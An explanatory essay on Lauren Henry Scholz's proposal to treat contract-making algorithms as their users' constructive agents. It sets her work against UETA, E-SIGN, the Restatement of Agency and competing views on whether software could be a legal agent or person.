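# Lauren Henry Scholz on agency law, not personhood, for autonomous software

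## The legal problem of contracts that software makes

An algorithmic contract is one in which an algorithm, not a human, determines whether a party takes on an obligation, or on what terms. The standard example is share trading between two firms that each run a trading program. One program offers 10,000 shares at a price it has just calculated, the other accepts within milliseconds, and nobody at either firm has seen the price. Both firms will treat the result as a sale, so one owes shares and the other owes money. But a contract rests on promises, and a program cannot have obligations. Lawyers therefore have to explain who has promised what to whom, and which rule makes the programs' output count as promises by the firms.

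Lauren Henry Scholz, who teaches contracts, commercial law and privacy at Florida State University, has worked on this problem for about a decade. According to her curriculum vitae (Scholz, 2025), she first presented the work in March 2016, while she was a postdoctoral fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project. The resulting article, *Algorithmic Contracts* (Scholz, 2017), opens with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 9%. Algorithms were deciding when to trade and at what price, and Scholz points out that each of those trades was also a legally binding contract. She proposes treating such software as its user's "constructive agent", as if it were an agent although it is not a person. The proposal borrows from the ordinary rules on contracts and on human agents.

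### Agreeing to particular terms

Judges decide whether two parties have agreed by looking at what each party said and did, and how a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood it. Lawyers call this objective assent. A buyer who signs an order for 100 chairs while privately meaning to order 10 has ordered 100, unless the seller knew of the mistake.

As Scholz reads the doctrine, however, a party's conduct must show that it is willing to be bound by a contract with particular terms, not just that it wants to make some contract. A firm that switches on a trading program plainly shows that it wants to trade, but it is less clear that the firm has shown it is willing to sell 10,000 shares at the exact price the program set an hour later.

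People bind themselves every day to terms they have never read. The contract theorist Randy Barnett explains that a customer who accepts a standard form consents to be legally bound, having decided that reading it is not worth the time. Scholz takes this as the conventional view of form contracts but denies that it covers black box algorithms, whose decisions their users cannot work out in advance. The terms of a form already exist when the customer accepts them, but there is no fixed set of terms yet when a firm starts a black box algorithm. She also distinguishes the use of such an algorithm from an agreement to sell at next month's market price. The parties to that agreement have already bound themselves and left one term to a formula, whereas a firm that trades through a black box algorithm leaves it to the program whether the firm is bound at all.

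Scholz concludes from this that courts applying existing doctrine would probably not enforce black box contracts. She also doubts that these contracts satisfy the requirement of consideration, which is that each side give something in return for what it gets, because modern courts look for a bargain between the parties and here the programs did the bargaining.

The conclusion can be disputed, because objective assent concerns what the other side can see. A firm that uses a program to trade, knowing that other traders will act on its bids, arguably shows them that it will honour any bid the program makes. Scholz concedes that businesses already treat these contracts as binding, though she attributes this largely to custom. In 2017 she still thought it unclear whether a court would enforce one.

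### How a human agent binds a company

The problem of a party that did not choose its own contract terms is much older than software. Companies have always had to contract through other people, and agency law governs when they can do so. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, defines agency as a relationship in which one person or entity (the agent) and another (the principal) agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The fullest statement of the American rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), in which a private body of judges, practitioners and professors summarizes court-made law. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily.

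Suppose a furniture company employs a clerk to buy timber and sets a limit of $50,000 per order. The clerk orders oak for $30,000. The clerk has actual authority to place the order because the clerk reasonably believes, from what the company has said or done, that the company wants it placed. The company therefore owes the supplier the price.

Instructions never cover everything, so actual authority extends to what the agent reasonably takes them to include. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of an assistant whose employer says at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone. The assistant pays $150 for one courier when others charge $100 and $75. The assistant had authority to choose the most expensive service only if it was reasonable to believe the employer would want it.

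Suppose the company then cuts the clerk's limit to $20,000 without telling anyone outside, and the clerk places another $30,000 order with a supplier who has filled such orders for years. The clerk lacks actual authority, but the company must still pay because the clerk has apparent authority. Apparent authority requires that the supplier reasonably believe the clerk may place the order, and that this belief be traceable to something the company said or did. The clerk's own claims of authority would not be enough. The clerk has still wronged the company, since an agent has a duty to stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions.

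The company can become bound even by an order that the clerk had neither kind of authority to place. If the clerk buys a sawmill and the company learns of the purchase and decides to keep the sawmill, it has ratified the purchase, and the law treats the clerk as having had actual authority from the start. Ratification requires knowledge, and *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes a conscious and affirmative decision by a principal who has full knowledge of the relevant events.

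That court applied the rule strictly in a case that the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises. A marketing firm had sent an unlawful text message, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. Four were not liable because the firm was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with the firm but was also not liable, because it did not know of the violation or have information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

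The law also treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. If a supplier quotes $3,000 for timber worth $30,000, and a company's clerk notices the missing zero and accepts, the company cannot later plead that its directors were unaware of the mistake. Agency law appeals to Scholz in large part because it lets a court attribute both knowledge and intent to a principal that took no direct part in the deal.

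Agency law also covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as injuring someone by carelessness. An employer is liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. If the clerk runs over a pedestrian on the way to inspect some timber, the pedestrian can sue the company. The employer is not liable under this rule when the employee pursues an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all. The rule applies only to employees, here meaning agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work.

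### Why a program is not an agent in law

The Restatement requires both principal and agent to be persons, so the trading program cannot simply take the clerk's place under the same rules.

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued in one's own name. A person in this sense need not be human. A Delaware corporation is a person because Delaware's corporate law makes it one. If the furniture maker is a corporation, it can own timber, owe the price and sue the supplier, separately from the people who work there. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, also uses the example of a Delaware corporation to explain the Restatement's approach, under which the law that creates an entity also determines whether it can be a principal or an agent. Section 1.04 of the Restatement lists as persons individuals, governmental bodies, organisations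 with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, and any other entity with that capacity.

In the comments to that section, the drafters exclude computer programs from the list. They write that a program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Animals and inanimate objects cannot be principals or agents either. The notes cite one case treating a dog as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute and another holding that a dog could not be sued.

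The requirement follows from the definition of agency, in which an agent consents to the relationship and then owes the principal loyalty and obedience. The drafters relied on an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own, and cannot be taken to court. Actual authority is also difficult to apply, since it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is not obvious what reasonable belief would mean for a program that prices shares.

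The drafters qualified their classification with the words "at present", and Powell relies on that qualification. He argues that their reasoning fits software that follows fixed instructions in a predictable setting, but not systems that cope with events nobody anticipated, and he argues that the law should recognise such systems as persons. Desai and Riedl, by contrast, hold that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that agency law is more useful as a list of harms engineers should prevent than as a set of rules to apply to AI agents directly.

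If a program is only an instrument, there is no second person whose authority a court could examine. Any message the program sends is then the user's own act, like a letter typed on the user's typewriter.

### The statutes on electronic agents

American legislation started from this picture of software as a tool. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that takes effect only where a state legislature enacts it. Scholz reported 47 adopting states. Illinois became the 49th in June 2021, according to the insurance-law site Insure Reinsure, and the law firm Proskauer, in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), counted 49 states and the District of Columbia. New York is the only state that uses its own statute instead. States' versions of UETA differ, and DLA Piper (2021) notes that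 California's has a much longer list of exempt transactions.

UETA calls software like the trading programs an "electronic agent", which it defines as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. The word "agent" is misleading, because the drafters say in their official comments that an electronic agent is a machine and a tool, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

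Under Section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they arrived at. The drafters give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stock data fall within set limits, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order because it falls within the supplier's own limits. They wanted to defeat the argument that no contract can exist if no human had any intention at the moment of agreement. They wrote that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

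Congress dealt with the same subject in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A court may not deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents helped form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A state that enacts UETA in its official form can displace this federal rule with its own. New York has not done so, but Proskauer quotes a New York appeals court that treated E-SIGN's basic rule as part of the state's law. Under that rule, electronic contracts have the same effect as paper ones.

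### When the software's act counts as the user's

Neither E-SIGN nor UETA contains a full test for attribution. E-SIGN requires attribution but does not define it. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which nearly restates the question. In their prefatory note, UETA's drafters leave attribution to law outside the Act, but a few paragraphs later they state that the actions of machines will bind the user whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

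This hardly matters for the carmaker, because its managers chose the limits and an order within those limits carries out what they had in mind. The drafters were thinking of programs of this kind, which can act only within their preset programming. They did foresee that artificial intelligence might one day produce software that learns from experience and rewrites its own instructions, and they suggested that courts could then read the definition of "electronic agent" to cover it. That reading would still leave open whether a bargain the user never contemplated is the user's act.

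Scholz reports that some courts have read UETA as making all electronic contracts enforceable, though none of those cases involved black box algorithms. She thinks this reading is a mistake, and the statute's text gives her good support. UETA forbids courts to reject a contract *solely* because it is electronic, and section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed, leaving its terms to the general law. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that the new legislation did not resolve the hard questions of enforceability, and Scholz found in 2017 that courts and legislatures had come no closer to resolving them.

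The drafters' remarks about tools and their users firmly support the opposing reading, which holds the user responsible. Proskauer, writing about present-day AI agents, also reads UETA as making the user responsible by default. But the firm points out an assumption in the comment on section 14, that the machine's programmer and its user want the same thing. A developer might build a shopping tool that favours the developer's commercial partners over better offers, in which case the programming would not reflect the buyer's intention.

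UETA's rules on error help only a little. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes undo the transaction, for instance if the program offered no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly. If the program itself makes the error, and the parties had not agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it, the contract and other law, including the law of mistake, govern.

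When a human clerk places a strange order, a court can ask what the company told the clerk, what it led the supplier to believe, and whether it kept the goods after learning of the order. The statutes don't give courts similar questions to ask when a trading program does nothing its code forbids but makes a contract that nobody at the firm would have made.

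## Scholz's proposal: treat the software as a constructive agent

In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz first sorts contracts that involve an algorithm to identify the minority that are difficult to handle under existing law.

### Sorting algorithmic contracts

Scholz first sorts algorithms by what a company leaves them to decide. A spreadsheet that a buyer uses to work out a bid is a "mere tool", because the buyer still decides whether to bid. An algorithm is an "artificial agent" if its user gives it an objective and leaves it to make choices that change the user's legal relationships. Scholz cites a 1992 case in which a federal district court declined to regard an algorithm as a mere tool, because the algorithm weighed the factors that determined a trucking company's safety rating. The case is distant support, since the dispute was about whether the government had to disclose the algorithm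 under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody had used it to make a contract.

An artificial agent can fill a gap in a contract or negotiate the contract itself. Scholz's example of gap-filling is an airline's algorithm that sets ticket fares from factors such as how close the departure date is, what events are on in the destination city and how many flights serve the route. The passenger can only accept or decline the fare. She thinks existing rules on incomplete contracts can deal with most such sales, although a very wide gap might leave too little agreed for a court to enforce.

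The airline example does not fit the gap-filler category well. Scholz's abstract describes gap-fillers as algorithms that run after the parties have agreed, but the airline's algorithm chooses what price to offer before the passenger buys, which is close to negotiating. In *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age*, an April 2018 essay, Scholz widened the definition to algorithms that run either before or after the parties agree. Her example there is Amazon, which gives every buyer the same standard terms but uses algorithms to set each buyer's price.

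Negotiating algorithms choose which terms to offer or accept, or whom to deal with. Scholz's main example is high-frequency trading, which accounted for more than half the volume on American markets even by the conservative estimates she cites. Some trading programs carry out a large order a person has already decided on, splitting it up and timing the pieces to get the best price. Others search the market for small opportunities and trade on them.

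Scholz calls a negotiating program a "clear box" if the firm using it can predict how it will behave. Starting such a program can be enough to show that the firm is willing to be bound, provided the possible outcomes are foreseeable and limited. The difficult contracts come from black box algorithms, which firms use to find deals that no human analyst would have thought of.

### Two fictions that would make the contracts enforceable

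Scholz doubts that a company has agreed to the terms its black box algorithm reaches. She also argues that the company's promise may be illusory, meaning that it commits the company to nothing. "I will buy your timber if I feel like it" is an illusory promise. In her view, a company that tells its program to make any deal that serves the business has committed itself to little more than that.

This argument seems weaker than the one about assent. The instruction to the program may not commit the company to anything, but the offer that reaches the other side is for 10,000 shares at a stated price. Scholz's point is that the company left it to the program whether to be bound at all. That answers the objection only if a court looks for commitment when the company starts the program, not when the offer goes out.

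Scholz argues that a court could enforce the contracts under current law only by adopting one of two fictions. It could treat the algorithm as a mere tool, so that whatever the algorithm does expresses its user's will. Or it could accept that the algorithm makes decisions but assume that a sophisticated company can foresee them. Scholz considers both false. She challenges the second by citing studies showing that companies understand even their own arbitration clauses less well than courts tend to assume.

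The law uses many fictions, and Scholz's own proposal depends on one, so the two fictions she criticizes cannot be rejected just because they are false. Her practical objection is that they give companies too little reason to monitor their software. But a court that consistently held companies to whatever their tools did would give them a strong reason to monitor. Her objection is more convincing as a description of the uncertainty in 2017, when a company could treat its trades as binding and still deny that it had intended any particular one.

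Almost nobody had litigated the point by then. According to Scholz, this was because trading firms deal with each other repeatedly, regulators police finance, and very few people used contracts written in code. She expected disputes once algorithmic contracting spread to other industries, because companies would challenge these contracts whenever it suited them.

### The constructive agent

Lawyers call something "constructive" when, for a particular purpose, the law treats it as existing whether or not it does. Scholz proposes that courts treat a company that contracts through an algorithm as having the knowledge and intent it would have had if a human agent had done the same work. Suppose a purchasing program, instead of a clerk, receives the $3,000 quote for $30,000 worth of timber, flags it as an anomaly and accepts it. The company still could not plead that none of its staff had noticed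 the anomaly.

Scholz takes the agency model from a list of legal options for artificial intelligence that the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig set out in 1981. The other options were product liability and the rules on dangerous animals, slaves, people of diminished capacity, children and persons. She chooses agency because algorithms that make contracts do the work a human agent would do, and because agency law has rules on attributing knowledge and intent.

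Scholz is concerned with what the company owes, and she thinks a court can decide that by treating the algorithm as a "quasi-agent", without finding that it is a person. She sets aside whether algorithms can be persons, or agents in the traditional sense, and writes that "Nothing in this analysis suggests that algorithms could or should be considered persons". The idea of an agent without legal personality comes from a 2009 article by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, which she cites.

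Scholz relies on algorithms not being persons under present law. She says an algorithm therefore cannot make a contract on its own behalf, and she points to a parallel in copyright. An employer usually owns what its employees create at work, but a company cannot acquire a work from an algorithm in this way, because the algorithm is not a person who can transfer rights. The article treats personhood as unnecessary for solving the contract problem, but it does not try to refute those who favour giving it to software in future.

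Martha Ertman reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends new legal scholarship. Ertman understood Scholz as treating algorithms like servants, with the company bound through *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' torts. Scholz does call such algorithms servants, but the published proposal depends on authorisation and ratification, which are rules about contracts. On torts, Scholz says only that the user of an algorithm remains liable for what it does, without explaining the basis for that liability.

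Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* as its Reporter, is more wary of borrowing from agency law. According to Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, DeMott regards AI agents as instruments that developers create and users deploy, and warns that selective borrowing could detach legal terms from the doctrines that give them meaning. DeMott still thinks that attributing an AI agent's knowledge to its user could simplify litigation. Mik doubts this because the rule for attributing knowledge was made for what people know, and information stored in a neural network's weights is hard to extract. This doubt is weaker for the timber quote, which the program would probably have logged, than for something a model might have inferred from its training data.

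### How a company authorises or ratifies its algorithm's contracts

Scholz applies both authorisation and ratification to algorithms and expects ratification to be more common. A company would have to predict a black box algorithm's contracts in some detail to authorise them in advance, and many companies cannot or would not want to make such predictions.

Ratification requires objective evidence that the company knew what the algorithm had done and chose to be bound by it. Scholz suggests at least three ways a company could supply such evidence:

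- It could run a second program, which she calls a "stalking algorithm", to report in real time on what the contracting algorithm is doing and suggest why.
- It could insure itself against the algorithm's unpredictability.
- It could have a person approve each transaction, which she considers the simplest way.

Of these, human approval fits the doctrine best, because a person who approves a deal has agreed to its particular terms. But it removes the problem that the constructive agent was meant to solve, and a firm that trades in milliseconds could not use it. A monitoring program gives the company information about each contract, but a court could not say that the company had chosen anything until someone read the reports or at least kept the benefit of the deals. Insurance fits worst, because buying a policy shows only that the company expected surprises, and it may know nothing about the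 contract in dispute.

Insurance makes more sense as evidence that the company accepted the risk of its algorithm's decisions in advance, but Scholz did not make that argument in 2017. Although she acknowledged that principals usually answer for their agents' mistakes because they took the risk of using an agent, she classed assumption of risk as a tort concept that does not show agreement to a contract. In her 2018 essay on consumers, she called arguments from assumption of risk "highly persuasive" for contracts between businesses.

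She also makes little use of apparent authority, which would shift the focus from what the company knew to what it led the other side to believe. Without it, the other side depends heavily on what the company does after the deal, and the company might keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest.

### Why the company should answer

Scholz bases her policy argument on the difference between using an algorithm inside a company and using one to deal with others. A business that relies on a program for internal decisions can manage the risk itself. When many businesses trade with each other through algorithms, no one keeps track of the combined risk, and Scholz says flash crashes are the result. She would therefore place responsibility at the point where rights pass from one party to another, where contract law already operates.

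Scholz wants the loss from a deal to fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. She cites a 1975 case in which the court held an employer to a contract that an assistant manager had made without authority, because the employer was better placed than anyone else to control its assistant managers. A company that uses a trading algorithm is in a similar position. It may not be able to predict the next trade, but it can cap the price or switch the program off, while the other party sees only an offer. This reasoning supports a broader rule than ratification, since the employer in the 1975 case had neither authorised nor accepted the contract.

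Scholz also thinks people need to be able to identify who is responsible for a judgment, including one that a company has delegated to software. She worries that companies with market power could use algorithms to take most of the gain from each transaction while appearing objective.

Her remaining reason is that society loses information about people's preferences when algorithms do the choosing. Someone who buys a brick house near good hiking trails, for example, reveals a preference that the market price alone would not show. Treating the software as a constructive agent would not obviously restore that information, because a court can attribute an intention to a company after the event without revealing what anyone there wanted. If anything, her argument better supports requiring human approval or refusing to enforce the contract.

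### The DAO

Scholz tests the proposal on The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund that existed as code. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain on which people can publish programs that carry out transactions automatically. In 2016 it raised $150 million from the public to invest in cryptocurrency start-ups. That June, a hacker exploited weaknesses in the code and drained $50 million.

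Ethereum's users disagreed about whether this was theft or a valid transaction under the rules the investors had accepted. The disagreement split the blockchain into Ethereum, which reversed the withdrawal, and a rival version called Ethereum Classic, which let it stand. Scholz knew of no legal action against anyone involved.

Scholz thinks that under existing doctrine, contracts made by a fund like the DAO would probably be unenforceable, because the investors' intentions are too remote from what the code does. Under her proposal, the DAO could be the investors' agent and bind them through its code. The investors could not recover their money from the hacker, and the hacker could sue them for breach of contract if the money had not arrived. She calls this position "rather harsh" but defends it because it would encourage the funds' creators and investors to take more care. She leaves open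 whether public policy should limit how code can bind people, and which code counts as a contract.

The result is hard to derive from the agency rules Scholz relies on. Ratification does not explain it, since investors who wanted their money back had not accepted the withdrawal. Authorisation explains it only if they had agreed beforehand to anything the code allowed, including what its programmers had overlooked. If a human fund manager had made the payment, a recipient who knew the investors would never have approved it could not have relied on apparent authority. Scholz's conclusion therefore makes the investors responsible for more than ordinary agency law would, and is closer to strict liability, under which they would answer for the code whatever they knew or intended.

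The DAO is also an unusual black box. Its rules were written in advance and ran as programmed, so its investors were surprised by a flaw in the code rather than by the decision of a program that had learned from experience.

### Market manipulation and intent

Scholz also applies the proposal outside contract formation, to illegal trading by algorithms. Gregory Scopino, a former employee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, had described plainly illegal trading practices that algorithms routinely carry out. The commission could not win cases against the firms that used the algorithms because the law required specific intent or outright recklessness, and the algorithms' conduct was too remote from what the firms had intended.

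Scholz objects that firms rely on their algorithmic trades as binding contracts, which implies that they intended each one, but deny having that intent when a regulator accuses them of fraud. She argues that if the algorithm were the firm's constructive agent, the regulator could attribute the necessary intent to the firm.

Treating the software as a constructive agent would stop a firm from claiming that it never meant to make the trade, but it would not show that the firm meant to manipulate the market. A firm may want to sell 10,000 shares at the price its program chose and have no plan to deceive other traders. When a human agent commits fraud, a court can investigate that person's purpose and attribute it to the principal. Scholz does not explain how a court would identify a purpose to deceive in a program that learned a profitable strategy by trial and error. Her argument is strongest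 where a firm's monitoring program reported the trading pattern and the firm let the trading continue, because the firm's staff would then have known about the pattern or had the means to know.

### Consumers

The 2017 article is mainly about businesses, and Scholz leaves consumer contracts for later work. She discusses fares that an algorithm tailors to each passenger, but treats their fairness as a separate question from whether the parties have made a contract.

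In the 2018 essay, Scholz describes her approach to contracts between businesses as permissive and refers to businesses being "strictly liable" for what an algorithm does in forming a contract. She argues that because businesses can afford to sue each other, they will have reason to decide in advance who bears which losses. Strict liability goes further than the 2017 article, in which she wanted evidence that the company knew of the algorithm's act and intended to be bound. If a trading program made a ruinous sale and the firm repudiated the sale as soon as it found out, strict liability would bind the firm, but ratification would not.

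Scholz argues that consumers should have more protection than businesses. Standard contracts between businesses tend to reflect the common interests of companies that deal with each other regularly, while consumers know less about the terms and cannot change them. People also have rights that they cannot sign away. American commercial law already has rules that apply only to merchants, so separate standards for businesses and consumers would not be new.

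Scholz suggests several existing doctrines that could limit enforcement of these contracts. One is undue influence, which makes a contract voidable when someone misuses power or trust to override another person's will. She thinks a company might do this if its algorithm knew a shopper's particular weaknesses. She would also consider arguments from mental capacity, on the ground that consumers are at a serious disadvantage in processing information, and from procedural unconscionability, which concerns unfairness in how the parties reached the deal. She proposes no specific framework and says only that some of these contracts may be unenforceable.

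Such arguments may be hard to win. A personalised price can be unfair without depriving the buyer of free will, and an adult who overpays for a flight does not usually lack mental capacity. Scholz herself observed in a footnote to the 2017 article that consumers have had less success with such defences than with arguments that no contract was formed. The essay covers consumers who face a company's algorithm, but not a shopper whose own AI agent makes a bad purchase, although the 2017 constructive-agent proposal extends in principle to individuals as well as companies.

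### Later work

In *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Privacy* (2019), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on smart contracts, Scholz uses privacy terms as a case study for limits on consumer contracts. She argues that contracts have severely eroded consumers' privacy over two decades without consumers deliberately choosing this. She fears that terms customised for each person could threaten civil liberties unless the law supplies default rules or gives companies fiduciary incentives, meaning reasons to be loyal to the people they deal with.

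Scholz returned to the constructive agent in *Algorithms and Contract Law* (2020), which describes the American economy's gradual shift from form contracts to algorithmic contracts. In the abstract, she blames inconsistent court decisions on generalists' confusion about the technology. She recommends that courts explicitly treat algorithms as constructive agents of the companies they serve, a principle she thinks judges without technical training could apply.

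Scholz's curriculum vitae lists later work on the subject, including a chapter called "Private Law and Algorithmic Governance" in a 2025 Oxford handbook and a talk on "Algorithmic Contracts and Remedies" at the Hebrew University in May 2024. In April 2024 she spoke to an AI policy study group at Google DeepMind on "AI Agents and fiduciary duties". The 2017 article used agency law to settle what a company owes to others for its algorithm's contracts, and did not discuss the loyalty that a human agent owes to its principal.

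## Other proposals for the legal status of software

Scholz took the idea of an agent without legal personality from Samir Chopra, a philosopher at Brooklyn College, and Laurence White, a lawyer who specialises in technology and financial regulation. Chopra and White also wrote a book that its publisher presents as a case for legal personhood, but on contracts they agree with Scholz more than they disagree. Other scholars disagree with her more deeply, either because they regard software as only a tool or because they would rely on something other than agency law.

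### Chopra and White on agency

In *Artificial Agents* (2004), Chopra and White compared five ways of explaining how a program's deals could bind the company that runs it. Their 2009 article, which Scholz cites, lists six. Four are minor adjustments to existing law. Scholz builds on a more radical option, which treats the program as a legal agent without legal personality. Only the most radical option makes the program a legal person.

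Like Scholz, Chopra and White think "mere tool" becomes a less realistic description as programs gain autonomy. They point out that a company is liable for everything its tool does, including mistakes, which is stricter than the rule for human agents. They expect this strict liability to become unjust and inefficient when autonomous programs behave erratically.

Chopra and White are more optimistic than Scholz about ordinary contract doctrine. Scholz doubts that a company which starts a black box algorithm has shown that it accepts the particular terms the algorithm reaches. Chopra and White argue that acting autonomously is different from acting unpredictably. A good employee makes many decisions the employer does not know about at the time, but stays within well-defined boundaries. If a program does the same, other traders can reasonably assume that the company agrees to its deals. This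 argument fits a pricing program that stays close to the market better than it fits software that a firm uses because it finds deals no analyst would have thought of.

Chopra and White prefer agency law because it already has rules for attributing one actor's deals to another. A company's program would have authority to make the contracts that the company had permitted and equipped it to make. Some critics object that only a person can consent to be an agent. Chopra and White reply that Roman slaves could make contracts for their masters without being legal persons, and that Anglo-American law requires no contract between principal and agent, only a principal who is willing to let the agent bind it. This reply is incomplete for American law, since the Restatement's definition of agency also requires the agent's consent. Chopra and White also concede that courts would have to adapt the rule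 that an agent must be of sound mind.

The choice between these options matters most when a program behaves erratically and makes a deal that its company would have refused. The 2004 paper gives these consequences:

| How the law treats the program | When an erratic deal binds the company | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| As a mere tool | Always, unless courts add a requirement of reasonableness | The company can often recover its loss from the program's designer |
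| As the means by which the company makes an offer to the world, or shows an intention to agree | Generally only if the other party could reasonably believe the company would have agreed | None specified |
| As a legal agent without personality | Only if the deal was within the program's actual or apparent authority | The other party cannot sue the program, but may have a product liability claim against the designer |
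| As a legal person | Only if the deal was within the program's actual or apparent authority | The other party can sue the program for exceeding its authority |

The later book also considers how a program might exceed its authority. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, quotes the book's account of "induction errors", in which a program with some discretion makes a contract its principal objects to, because it generalised wrongly from contracts the principal did not mind. Suppose a furniture company has never objected when its purchasing program paid slightly more than usual for scarce oak. The program infers that scarcity justifies any price and pays triple. The company probably has to pay if the program is a tool, but if the program is a legal agent, the company might escape the contract by showing that the program exceeded its authority.

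It is not obvious that the company should escape liability. The 2004 paper left the efficient allocation of such risks to economists, although Chopra (2012) said in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, a blog post about the book, that agency allocates them better. Scholz wants losses to fall on whoever could have prevented them most cheaply, which here is usually the company, because it could have set a maximum price. The supplier's claim is weak only if triple the usual price should have made it suspicious. Apparent authority can take that into account, because it depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe.

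Chopra and White also differ from Scholz on contracts. They would have a court look mainly at what the company permitted before the deal and how things appeared to the other party. Scholz's 2017 article relies mostly on ratification, which depends on what the company knew and did afterwards. Chopra and White's approach therefore gives the other party more certainty when the contract is made.

Chopra sees a further use for agency in privacy law. A company might argue that it does not invade its customers' privacy if only software reads their emails. If the software is the company's legal agent, a court can treat the company as knowing what the software has read.

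### Whether software could be a legal person

The University of Michigan Press describes Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) as "Arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent". The book covers personhood in the last of its five chapters, after agency, contracts, knowledge and torts, and considers "dependent" and "independent" legal personality separately. Kurki, who adapts the distinction, explains that dependent persons use their legal powers under someone else's supervision, as a child does under a guardian's, while independent persons normally need none.

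Chopra and White conclude that software could in principle meet the conditions for either status. In the book's conclusion, which Chopra reprinted in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, they argue that the decision depends mainly on the software's place in social and economic life. Lawmakers would consider whether it can control money, whether its users would give it enough capital, and whether the benefits of recognition exceed costs such as registers and insurance. The law might treat software as a person fairly early for convenience, but might not grant it independent personality until it has more sophisticated abilities.

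The book does not recommend taking this step now. Contributors to an online symposium concentrated on the personhood chapter, and Chopra (2012) complained in another post that they might leave readers thinking the book advocated personhood. He thought existing law might even allow software to count as a person for making contracts, but that treating it as a legal agent would produce the same results with less change. According to Chopra's *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* (2012), the law professor Sonia Katyal asked whether the case for personhood was yet as strong as the historical case for corporate personhood. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, agreed with the book's analysis of agency but questioned several parts of its argument for personhood.

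Chopra and White had been firmer in their 2004 paper, where they found personhood neither necessary nor desirable as a way to explain contracts. The main practical advantage of personhood is that the other party could sue a program that exceeded its authority, but they thought people rarely relied on that kind of claim. They also doubted that anyone could say where one program ends and another begins, since a thousand communicating copies of a trading program might be one person or a thousand. A judgment against a program is also worth little unless the program has assets.

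The publisher's summary therefore leaves out both the conditions and the timing. It does have some basis, because the paper and the book both end by predicting that, once software wields significant executive power, refusing it personhood would achieve nothing except a chauvinistic protection of human status. Scholz makes no such prediction. She adopts legal agency without personality as a complete answer to the contract problem, whereas Chopra and White regard it as the first change to make.

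### Software as its user's instrument

Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, would not make even that first change, because she regards an AI agent as an instrument however autonomously it works. In Mik's account of DeMott's 2026 article, an agent in law must compensate people for certain losses, so it needs its own assets. An AI agent has neither assets nor legal capacity. Legal capacity comes from a decision of the legislature, not from technical complexity.

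The strength of the tool approach is its simplicity, since nobody has to work out what authority the software had. In Kurki's example, a bank's software trades shares faster than any human could follow. If the software is a tool, every trade is the bank's own, and the bank is strictly liable on whatever contracts the software makes. Scholz rejects the tool approach as a fiction, but her own 2017 proposal would let the bank contest liability by denying that it had authorised or ratified a trade, which the tool approach would not.

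DeMott sees a limited use for agency law. A company that presents a "non-person tool" to the public as able to act for it could be liable under the rules on apparent authority, which protect people who cannot find out what the tool's instructions were. Mik replies that this is redundant if the software is a tool, because its user is liable anyway. She also doubts that the rules fit, because they assume that the other party sees two actors, a principal and an agent. A customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks only of Amazon.

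Mik's example is persuasive for software built into a company's own website. It is less persuasive for an AI agent that writes to suppliers under its own name as a company's "purchasing assistant", since a supplier might well ask what the assistant is allowed to buy. Apparent authority is also not entirely redundant. If courts ever excuse companies from their tools' most extreme mistakes, they will need a test of what the other side could reasonably believe, and apparent authority already provides one.

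### Agreements and companies

Shawn Bayern, who works at the same law school as Scholz, avoids the question of authority by starting from an agreement between people. In a 2015 article that Kurki discusses, Bayern sets out what he calls the process-agreement equivalence principle. A contract can make someone's obligations depend on the state of any process, such as the temperature on a given day, the behaviour of a dog or the output of an algorithm. The parties could agree that a builder's duties end when a certain program classifies the work as satisfactory. The program would then have real power over the builder's legal position, although it is neither a person nor an agent.

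A furniture company and a timber supplier could use the same principle for purchases by signing a framework agreement that makes any order confirmed by both their programs binding. This largely meets Scholz's concern about letting a program determine whether a contract exists, because people at both companies have knowingly accepted the procedure. Scholz's proposal is most useful when two companies' programs deal with each other for the first time and the companies have no such agreement.

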